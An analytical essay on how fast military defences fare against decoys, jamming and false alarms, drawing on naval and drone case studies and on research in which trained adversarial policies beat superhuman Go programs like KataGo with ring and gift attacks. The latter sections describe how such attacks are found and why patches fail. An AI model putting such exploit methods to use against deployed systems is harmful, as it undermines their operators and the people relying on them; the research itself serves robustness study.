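On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocet missiles at a British task force. One missile hit the destroyer Sheffield and killed 20 of its crew.

The British government told Parliament that the carrier Invincible had detected a contact consistent with the jets 13 minutes before the Sheffield was hit (Hansard, 2000). Invincible's crew dismissed it because the force had seen many false contacts in the previous few days. Six minutes before the impact, the destroyer Glasgow picked up the jets' radar and alerted the other ships, which gave the Sheffield about five minutes' warning.

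The Sheffield's own warning receiver missed the signal because the ship was using a satellite transmitter that interfered with it (Hansard (1986)). The crew therefore knew of the threat only from another ship's report. According to Strasam's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*, which reworks a 2006 statement by Nick Batho, the ship's air-warfare officer, there had already been many reports of this radar, and all had turned out to be friendly Sea Harriers. Batho also says he was expecting bombs because intelligence reports had wrongly stated that Argentina could not yet fire Exocets from these jets.

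Batho had left the operations room, which he now calls a serious error of judgement. He returned before the missile struck but did not fire chaff, clouds of metal strips that decoy a missile's radar. The Sheffield carried 48 chaff rockets, and each pattern took 16. If the crew had fired a pattern after every report, they would probably have run out before the real attack.

Glasgow and another destroyer, Coventry, did fire chaff that day, according to HMS Coventry's *Our War*, and Glasgow went to action stations. Both had detected the radar themselves. Their response shows that a crew in the same force could react in the time available. According to the official inquiry, quoted by the defence analyst Richard Beedall, "it might have been possible to frustrate the attack" if Sheffield's crew had reacted quickly and correctly. Beedall also lists failures that had little to do with identification,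 including the failure of officers on the bridge to warn the rest of the ship as they watched the missiles approach.

An automatic system that relied on the Sheffield's own receiver would have been no quicker, because the ship's transmitter would have blinded it too. A data link that launched chaff when Glasgow detected the radar might have worked, but it would also have launched chaff in response to the Sea Harriers.

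### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. Officials have given three explanations for why nobody stopped it.

The day after the attack, two anonymous officials said that the enemy drone had arrived as an American drone was returning, and that troops may have mistaken it for the American one (Associated Press, *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken for a US drone*, 2024). About a week later, an official familiar with the military's first assessment said the base had probably not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it flew so low (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*). The same article reports that the base had no air defences able to shoot it down.

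The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, contradicts the second explanation and partly supports the first. An unknown object appeared on the base's radar four minutes before the explosion, while the watch team and their surveillance camera were following the American drone in to land. Team members told investigators that they had seen two objects and judged them to be birds or too far away to matter. The American drone probably distracted the team, but they may never have confused it with the attacking drone. The attackers may have timed the strike for the landing.

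Permission to fire sooner would have made little difference, because the base's only defences against drones were electronic systems for disabling or diverting them. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused the base both a system that could shoot drones down and a better radar. An airman who had served there told The Intercept (2024) that the existing radar was broken 80% of the time.

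A quick order to take cover could have saved lives. Investigators blamed the watch team for not assessing the object and found that the enlisted leader's crew did not feel empowered to make important decisions. The crew had received a warning of a possible drone attack 90 minutes earlier. If the alarm had been false, about 350 people would have lost some sleep, so the order would have been justified even if the object was very probably a bird. A computer with no authority to fire could have given the order.

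Earlier false alarms, or the fear of them, slowed the response on both ships. On the Stark, the main operator of the electronic warfare console had turned off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily. On the Sheffield, the crew had learned to doubt reports of the Argentine radar. Tower 22's radars could not tell drones from other objects, so its watch team had to judge whether each contact was a drone. An unreliable sensor can therefore make a force slow as well as inaccurate, because people stop reacting to it. Better identification would have given the defenders more time in all three cases.

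### Where fast defences worked

On 30 January 2024, two days after the attack on Tower 22, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the US destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea. The ship's Phalanx shot it down, US officials told CNN. The Stark carried the same type of gun, but it stayed on standby. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a mile in five seconds, too little time for a crew to discuss anything. One success is little evidence of how often the gun works, but it shows that the gun can stop a missile in the last few seconds.

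Israel's Iron Dome has a much longer record. Its computer predicts where each incoming rocket will land, and the system doesn't fire at those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors and time. Israel's military says Iron Dome stops around 90% of the rockets it targets. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued from videos of the smoke trails that the rate in 2012 may have been as low as 5%, because most interceptors approached from angles at which they could rarely destroy a warhead. The Israeli missile engineer Uzi Rubin rejected his analysis. Casualty counts don't settle the dispute, because sirens and shelters also save lives.

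Both systems have very little time, but their targets are easier to identify than those of most weapons. Few friendly or civilian objects fly low and fast straight at a destroyer from a mile away, or follow the arc of a rocket fired from Gaza. The nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 were also easy to distinguish. When a target is this distinctive and the sky around it is fairly empty, *p* in the firing rule is high from the start, so waiting adds little.

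The attacks that succeeded fit this description less well. The Exocets were distinctive once in flight, and an automatic gun might have stopped them. But the jet that launched them at the Stark looked like hundreds of others that had flown past. The Argentine jets' radar had been confused with the Sea Harriers', and the drone at Tower 22 arrived alongside a friendly one. Firing faster at these earlier stages would have meant firing at friendly aircraft.

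### From the Stark to the Vincennes

The Stark's rules of engagement allowed it to defend itself: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." But the briefings stressed the political risks of overreacting, and the Naval Institute's analysis suggests that this made crews slow even to recognise a threat.

Within four days of the attack, the message to American warships in the Gulf had become "defend yourselves", according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987), although the admiral in command said that the rules had not changed. The rules had changed by the time Sharp reported on 12 June, but the released findings do not describe the changes, so it is unclear how much more freely captains could fire.

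The Navy also reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, and both left the service. Other captains could see what happened to officers who waited too long. Will Rogers had the Stark in mind when he fired at Flight 655, and he kept his command afterwards.

The danger from a passing jet had barely changed. One attack on an American ship in about 330 missions is a rate of 0.3%, well within the range consistent with the earlier record. But how much a captain expected to suffer for each kind of mistake had changed, and this is enough to shift the point at which he fires.

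If the bell curves of the hypothetical sensor described earlier were centred only two standard deviations apart instead of six, crews that fired at anything beyond the midpoint would miss 16% of enemies and shoot at 16% of friends. If an inquiry into a missed attack led them to lower the threshold by one standard deviation, they would miss only 2% of enemies but shoot at half of all friends. The next inquiry would probably be about a wrongful shot, and its recommendations might lead crews to raise the threshold again. Better evidence, such as Crowe's climb-or-descent indicator, would reduce both errors.

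Being readier to fire may also have had benefits. No aircraft hit another American warship in the Gulf between the two disasters, though this could be because Iraqi pilots took more care. The attack on the Stark probably made Rogers less willing to spend his last minute checking the false reports he received, though it does not explain the reports themselves.

A similar pair of events occurred in Kuwait in 2026. On 1 March, an Iranian strike killed American troops at an operations centre in a port south of Kuwait City, more than ten miles from the main US base in the area (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15Es. Nobody has shown that the strike made the Kuwaitis quicker to fire on the F-15Es, but investigators should examine whether it did.

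## Field evidence on decoys, jamming and false signals

The crew of the Sheffield doubted a warning because friendly jets had so often set off the same warning by accident. An enemy can also cause false alarms on purpose. It learns what makes a weapon react, uses a cheap imitation to get the weapon to fire or give away its position, and attacks while the weapon is empty or exposed. A fast automatic response makes this easier because nobody has time to notice the trick before the weapon fires.

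Decoys also change *p*, the probability that an object is a real enemy. If a sensor cannot tell a decoy from a real weapon, its reading has an evidence ratio of one, so *p* is the share of real weapons among the objects that look like them. The enemy influences that share by deciding how many decoys to send.

### Torpedoes that chased noise

In September 1943, German submarines began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The submarines fired them mainly at Allied convoy escorts, which were loud but hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes. Nobody could correct a torpedo's course after it was launched.

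*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy analysis from 1946, reports that Allied intelligence knew by early 1943 that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo. The Allies already towed noisy devices to set off acoustic mines, and they adapted these to trail about 200 yards behind an escort ship. The British version, Foxer, gave off about 100 times as much sound power as a ship. A torpedo that homed in on the noisemaker would circle or weave behind it until the torpedo ran out of power.

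The analysts counted 51 probable hits by these torpedoes, 32 of them on escorts and other antisubmarine ships, seven of which were towing noisemakers at the time. This count alone doesn't show whether the noisemakers worked, because crews rarely noticed a torpedo that missed. Noisemakers cut the chance of a hit by 72% if the ships were towing them in half of the attacks, but made no difference if the ships were towing them in only 22%.

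Better evidence came from a submarine that the US Navy captured in June 1944 with two of the torpedoes aboard. In 20 test runs that October, the noisemakers gave good protection except when one worked erratically or a torpedo came from almost straight ahead. This was partly luck, because the noise was too strong for the torpedoes' steering circuit and made them swing so widely from side to side that they never passed directly over the noisemaker. The analysts worked out this cause only after the war, which shows that an enemy can deceive a weapon without fully understanding it.

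A towed noisemaker protected an escort, but it also made the ship harder to manoeuvre, interfered with its sonar and gave the submarine early warning of the ship's approach.

The Germans badly overestimated their new torpedo. In its first battle, before the noisemakers were in use, submarines sank three escorts and damaged a fourth beyond repair, but their captains claimed to have sunk 12, as Fisher (1993) recounts in *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*. Some torpedoes exploded in ships' wakes, which a submerged crew could easily mistake for a hit. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, concluded that attacking convoys was feasible again. By November the offensive had collapsed, which Fisher attributes to Allied aircraft, codebreaking and extra groups of warships as well as the noisemakers.

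### Luring air defences into firing

On 9 June 1982, Israel attacked Syria's surface-to-air missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It first sent in decoy drones that looked like attacking jets on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which gave away the radars' positions and left launchers waiting to be reloaded. Israeli missiles and aircraft then destroyed nearly all the batteries. Counts in different histories range from 17 of 19 to 29 of 30. Israel lost no piloted aircraft in the attack.

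This is the clearest case of an enemy completing all four steps. Decoys were one reason for the result, but Israel also jammed the Syrian radars and had spent months watching the batteries, which stayed in much the same places.

The US Air Force used a similar method against Iraq in 1991. It bought 44 target drones, which the Navy used to simulate enemy aircraft in training, and turned them into decoys, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*. A secret unit took 40 of them to Saudi Arabia, and the ruse "worked perfectly", according to the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2015). Navy pilots released smaller decoys from their jets on the first night of the war, according to HistoryNet.

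Major General Corder's plan combined decoys with jamming and anti-radiation missiles, according to a January 1992 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. If Iraqi crews switched on a radar to shoot at a decoy, a missile could follow the signal back to them, but with the radar off they had to fire blind. In many cases the crews "just shot the missiles in the air", according to *The Electronic Storm* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

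The museum credits the decoys with significantly reducing coalition losses. They probably helped, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the jamming, missiles and stealth aircraft used at the same time. Iraq's defences were also weaker than one might expect from their 58 missile batteries. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* describes their cover over strategic targets as "limited and thin".

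During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett's automatic gun fired at chaff meant to decoy an Iraqi missile and hit the battleship Missouri with four rounds, which did little damage. A British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down the missile. One accident cannot show how often a gun would make this mistake, but it does show that a weapon that reacts automatically to a signal may do so regardless of who sent it or why.

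### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia sends cheap decoys, mainly a model called the Gerbera, alongside its armed Shahed-type drones. Most figures on these raids originally come from the Ukrainian air force. The table uses the air force's September 2025 count, as reported by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It also uses two analyses from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank: *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) and *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The May figures are a forecast by the analyst Clément Molin, from Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026).

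| Month | Drones launched | Share that were decoys |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | At least 5,635 | 40–50% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% |
| May 2026 (forecast) | Over 7,000 | 30–40% |

The share of decoys can be higher in a large raid. On 5–6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones. About 300 were armed, and the rest, about 54%, were decoys.

Radar cannot distinguish armed drones from decoys, according to an Associated Press investigation summarised in Ukrinform's *AP*. Some decoys also carry cameras that transmit the location of Ukrainian air defences before the decoy is shot down, so a decoy can be useful to Russia even if it draws only one shot.

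Ukraine reports how many drones it stopped but not how many interceptors it fired, so it is harder to establish how much ammunition the decoys consume. Anokhin counts 4,245 interceptions and 886 hits in December 2025. If armed drones made all the hits, decoys made up 49% of the interceptions. The share of shots fired at decoys may be lower, since some of these drones probably crashed on their own or because of jamming.

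Anokhin argues that the largest raids are mainly meant to exhaust the defences so that more of Russia's expensive missiles get through. The decoys did not visibly help the armed drones. In the raids of 5–6, 22–23 and 26–27 December, 45% of the drones were decoys, and 12% of the armed drones hit anything, compared with 29% over the whole month. This comparison is rough because large raids often go deep into Ukraine, where the defences have longer to react. The analysis gives no hit rates for missiles, so it cannot show whether the decoys helped them.

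Russia has also exploited the way Ukrainians rank targets. A Shahed carrying a real air-to-air missile appeared in late 2025, and Russia later began fitting some drones with fake ones. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that Ukraine has many interceptor units and that "everyone will try to destroy such an 'important' target".

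Even if defenders learn to recognise the Gerbera decoy, letting it pass is risky because some may be armed. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has described a larger version with a 25-kilogram warhead.

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Both armies have since improved their dummies. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, says they closely resemble real equipment at the distances from which reconnaissance drones observe them, so operators have to cross-check with several sensors and watch how the object behaves. Those checks take time, but they avoid wasting missiles on decoys.

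### What it costs to shoot at everything

A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and an armed Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. At the midpoints of those ranges, the 353 decoys in the raid of 5–6 December cost Russia about $0.9 million, and the 300 armed drones cost $18 million.

The cost of stopping them depends on the weapon used. A Ukrainian charity puts the cost of intercepting one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones at anywhere from $2,000 to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). The charity advocates cheap interceptor drones, so it has a reason to stress the contrast. If the same range applied to the December raid, shooting down all 353 decoys with $2,000 interceptors that never missed would have cost $0.7 million, slightly less than the decoys cost Russia. A single $4 million missile would have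 cost more than four times as much as all the decoys together.

If each interception costs *c*, a share *p* of the drones are armed, and the defender cannot tell them from decoys, stopping one armed drone costs *c*/*p* on average. Here *p* was 300/653, or 46%.

| Cost of one interception | Cost per armed drone stopped | Saving from perfect identification |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,400 | $2,400 |
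| $4 million | $8.7 million | $4.7 million |

The defender should compare these costs with the damage the drone would do, not with the price of the drone. Spending $4,400 makes sense to protect almost any building, but spending $8.7 million makes sense only to protect something like a power station or many lives.

Identification is therefore worth a lot when ammunition is expensive and very little when it is cheap. A force with plenty of $2,000 interceptors can reasonably fire at every drone it sees, as long as no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. In the firing rule, *L* is then close to zero. This is a good argument for fast, undiscriminating fire, but only with a cheap, plentiful weapon. Supply matters as well as money, because a force may be unable to replace its large missiles before the next raid.

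### Jamming and the move to onboard guidance

Decoys draw weapons to the wrong target, but even a weapon aimed at the right target can miss because of jamming or spoofing. Many guided weapons find their position from satellite signals, which are weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out these signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the weapon steers to the wrong place without detecting the error.

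Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the rate had fallen to 6% after six weeks. Confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained that year also put the later rate below 10%. Ukraine depended on the shell and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure, except perhaps to get a better weapon.

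At a 70% hit rate, a gun crew needs an average of 1.4 shells per hit, and at 6% it needs about 17. In the random duel described earlier, the crew would have to fire nearly 12 times as fast to make up the difference. Excalibur is an example of how far a weapon's reliability can fall when an enemy changes the conditions, although it does not choose its own targets.

Jamming affected Russia's weapons too. Ukraine has used false satellite signals to lead Russian drones off course, and some have ended up in Belarus. Russia responded with antennas that reject interference better. By Anokhin's count, the share of launched drones that hit something rose from 3% in January 2025 to 19% in October. He names the antennas as one cause, along with attacks on targets closer to the front and video links that let operators steer around defences, but the effect of each cannot be separated using his figures.

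Designers have also turned to cameras and onboard software, which need neither satellites nor a radio link in the last part of the flight. Ukraine's interceptor drones were an early success. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that automatic guidance in the final stage made them much more effective and demanded less skill from operators, who only had to launch them towards a Russian drone. For attack drones, Bondar estimated in a 2025 paper for CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

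If that estimate is roughly right, it is strong evidence against the view that autonomy trades accuracy for speed. The software often replaces a pilot whose screen has just gone blank. But the gain is in hitting an object that somebody has already chosen, which is easier than deciding whether the object is real. A camera is immune to false satellite signals, but a wooden decoy rocket launcher can still fool it, and laboratory tests have found other ways to mislead image-recognition software.

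### How quickly each side adapted

By May 2026, Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to Ukrainian sources cited by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) in *A war of drones*, and Russian launches then declined. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. By August they made up as many as two thirds of the drones in some raids, according to a social media statement by the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, which Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*.

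The first jet model flew at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as the propeller version, and Meduza reports that newer jet models cost several times as much. In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet drones and stopped 91% of the others, according to its General Staff (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The figures may not be strictly comparable, since the second covers drones "neutralized" by any means. Still, this is evidence that a faster weapon can get through a defence that handled slower ones well.

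Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet drones in late September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). The rate rose to 80% by 6 December, according to the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi (quoted in Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

| New weapon or defence | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
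| German acoustic torpedo, September 1943 | Canada develops a towed noisemaker | 5 days |
| German acoustic torpedo, September 1943 | Larger US escorts generally carry noisemakers | About 4 months |
| Allied noisemakers, late 1943 | Germany designs a torpedo to resist them | Not in service by May 1945 |
| Excalibur shells in Ukraine | Russian jamming cuts the hit rate to 6% | 6 weeks |
| Large-scale use of interceptor drones, spring 2026 | Russia launches 1,500 jet drones in a month | 2 to 4 months |
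| Large-scale use of jet drones, July 2026 | Ukraine reports shooting down 80% | 5 months |

The quickest responses built on existing work or equipment. Canada's five-day response followed months of Allied work on noisemakers, and Russia had received its first jet drone in early 2025. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jet drones.

The recent Ukrainian percentages come from a government at war, which wants to reassure its citizens and persuade allies that their help is working. Some totals are also inconsistent. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), compiled partly from both sides' statements, lists at least 159 Russian missiles launched in November 2026 and at least 194 shot down. The upward trend in jet drone interceptions is more believable than any single figure, but it also comes from Ukrainian reports.

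This evidence doesn't show that people are harder to bait than machines. Syrian crews chose to fire at the Israeli decoys, and Ukrainian crews compete to shoot down fake missiles. Repeated alarms also wear people out, which doesn't happen to a program. Frontliner reports that few Ukrainian civilians now respond to alerts caused by Shahed swarms.

Copies of a program share its flaws, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, much as players have beaten superhuman Go programs by repeating one kind of trap. Once the owner finds the flaw, though, a software update can correct every copy at once, far faster than an army can retrain its crews.

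The owner can't correct the fault until it learns that the weapon is being fooled. An interceptor drone with a working video link shows its crew what it chased, so they can report a decoy the same day. The German torpedoes sent nothing back, and their owners believed the torpedoes had sunk four times as many escorts as they actually had. A drone that attacks alone because jamming has cut its radio link can't send anything back either, so if it dives into a dummy, its owner may record a hit.

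## Experiments in which weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Field reports rarely isolate the effect of one trick, because armies use decoys, jamming and missiles together. A board game is a cleaner test of whether an opponent can find and exploit a very skilled machine's errors, since researchers can repeat the same contest thousands of times. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

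KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. A neural network takes a board position and produces a list of plausible moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then plays those moves out, applies the network to the resulting positions, and corrects the first estimate. The program learns by playing against itself using the network and search together. Training then adjusts the network to predict the stronger moves that this combination finds.

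These experiments measure thinking time in search steps per move. Without search, KataGo's network is about as good as a leading European professional, and a few thousand steps make it much stronger than the best human.

A Go program's average-case performance is how well it does against ordinary opponents. Its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent that suits it least. An army that tests a weapon in exercises mostly measures average-case performance, but an enemy looks for the tactics the weapon handles worst.

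### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The program learned an adversarial policy, a way of playing meant to exploit one opponent's errors rather than to play well in general.

The attacker started with random settings and would have lost every game against the full program. So the researchers first matched it with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later to opponents that used more search. The attacker learned from every game, but KataGo was frozen and could not learn from its defeats. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

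Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that Go programs use. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a deeper weakness. Training it took just under 14% of KataGo's computing budget, or about three weeks on 100 graphics processors.

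In the new attack, the attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the attacker slowly fills in the points around the outside. The ring is now in danger, but the network rates it as safe. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human would without much thought. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

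With 4,096 search steps a move, well beyond human strength, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps it still lost 72% of 50 games. (A sample that small is compatible with anything from about 58% to 84%.)

The attacker is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single skill rating cannot represent this cycle, which is a problem for anyone who wants to buy a weapon based on its average score.

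Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without any retraining, the attacker won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that people outside the team were running online. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the ring attack against several leading programs.

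Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this had worked after a year and tried two other defences.

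The December 2023 version of KataGo, which was trained on known attacks, never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further against the new version, and its win rate rose to as much as 92%. It still made rings, with a slightly different arrangement of stones inside. Training the attacker took 8% as much computing as training the defended program.

A separate attacker found a new strategy, which the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence that should let it take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps.

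KataGo's developer added both attacks to the training positions in February 2024. By May, the retrained ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 steps had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games. They started from an attacker they had built in 2023, so the new one needed only about 290 processor-days of extra training, compared with 2,223 for the original. Attackers who keep old tools can sometimes use them to break a new patch with less computation.

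The second defence automated the contest between attacker and defender over nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the defender until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it could win again or reached its training limit. Each defender quickly learned to beat its training opponent in more than 95% of games at 256 steps.

After nine rounds, the final defender still lost many games to new attackers. One attacker that had continued through all the rounds won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 steps. Another, which had not played against any of the intermediate defenders, won 81% when the defender searched 512 steps. The defender had also become worse at ordinary Go, losing about two thirds of its games to the network it had started from. Hardening a weapon's program against tricks may likewise reduce the average performance that made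 it attractive.

**Attacks on a transformer network.** KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning each layer combines information from neighbouring points. One plausible theory was that such a network processes a ring of stones piece by piece and fails to detect that it closes. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a *transformer*, a design that can relate any point on the board to any other. It reached the level of top humans when it searched 32,768 steps, but it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker even when it searched 65,536. This attack was less efficient, since the retraining alone took about 70% as much computing as training the transformer. But the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games, so the two designs seem to share the weakness.

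Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that make the same mistakes. KataGo's developer gave a compatible explanation in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments. Rings seldom occur in self-play, so the network has few examples to learn from, and what it learns about ordinary fights does not carry over to rings. There are also a huge number of possible variations, and an attacker needs to find only one that the network misjudges. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with or without safe space of its own, and in a race to capture one enemy group or two.

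*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion from soon after the first attack, raised two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would fix, or it might have so many errors that somebody could always train a new attacker. The later results favour the second possibility but do not prove it, because nine rounds may have been too few.

### What longer thinking bought

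A program that searches more steps per move gives up speed for accuracy, so these experiments directly test how much the extra time helps. The table shows each attacker's win rate as its target searched longer.

| Target | Attacker | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 97% at 4,096 steps | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
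| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attacker | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker from the same nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

Extra search helped in every row, but by very different amounts. In the last row, searching for eight times as long almost eliminated KataGo's losses. In the first, KataGo still lost most of its games after searching for more than 2,000 times as long. Wang and colleagues say that ten million steps take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer. At that rate, 512 steps would take about a fifth of a second, 4,096 steps a second and a half, and 65,536 steps 24 seconds. So the separately trained attacker was a threat only to a program with very little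 time per move, while the one that beat the May 2024 version still won even with search times that would be long in missile defence.

The reason is that search corrects the network once it reaches a position that the network judges correctly. The gift attack depends on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, according to KataGo's developer, so a modest search gets past it. In a ring attack, the network can keep misjudging the position until just before the capture. Every search step before that point uses the same faulty judgement, so extra steps add little, like repeated IFF queries to a broken transponder.

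The attackers gained little from searching longer. Against KataGo at 4,096 steps per move, the original attacker did best with 128 to 600. It won with far less search than KataGo because it already had a plan that worked. A military that prepares such a plan in peacetime could likewise act quickly in battle without a faster weapon.

### Work since 2025

No published work has fixed the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They report that this cut the "attack probability" from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games by the original attacker. Their network is better at recognising rings, but they did not train a new attacker against it. KataGo's first defence looked perfect by the same kind of test and failed once somebody retrained the attacker.

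Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. He still called the underlying problem "unsolved". He said people usually grasp the idea of a ring after a few examples, whereas a network needs examples of nearly every variation and remains "mostly correct".

In mid-2026 KataGo released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It does not mention adversarial attacks. The earlier transformer lost to rings, which is a reason to expect that rings still work, but these networks are much stronger and someone would have to train an attacker against them to find out.

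Finding weaknesses may also come to take less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a method that looks for situations a game-playing program handles badly without training an opponent. Attackers and defenders can both use such methods, but defenders need them more, because finding attacks was the bottleneck in the nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

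### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Go should have been a favourable case for safety. The program's average skill was far above human level, and it had played millions of training games against itself. Each side could only place a stone or pass, and both could see the whole board. Even so, in the worst case the program lost to a player that amateurs beat. An enemy in war has many more options than a Go player. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the common assumption that a machine which outperforms people in tests will also be hard to fool.

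In an invented example, a fast autonomous system wins 99% of ordinary engagements but only 3% of those in which the enemy uses a trick that works on it, while a slower system under human control wins 80% of both. The autonomous system wins more often overall as long as the enemy uses the trick in fewer than about 20% of engagements. Testing beforehand can't measure that percentage, because the enemy chooses it. Once the enemy knows the trick works, it has a strong incentive to use it as often as possible.

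Human supervision would not necessarily help. An amateur could easily save the game by taking over from KataGo at the right moment, but would have to recognize that moment while the program was displaying a 99% chance of winning.

War differs from these experiments in serious ways, though. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked and play as many games as they could pay for. An army meets an enemy weapon a limited number of times, sees only some of what it does, and may lose people each time. The ring attack also takes most of a game to set up, during which KataGo makes dozens of bad moves. An air-defence system that makes one decision about one object gives an opponent much less opportunity to mislead it.

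KataGo also stayed the same while the attacker trained, so it most resembles a weapon that nobody can update during a campaign. An owner that could update its weapons would respond, and the experiments suggest that it could do so with fairly little effort once it had seen the attack, since every fixed attacker soon became nearly harmless. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an opponent is still learning to exploit it. The contest then depends on whether the owner notices its losses and updates its weapons before the enemy can find another variation of the attack.

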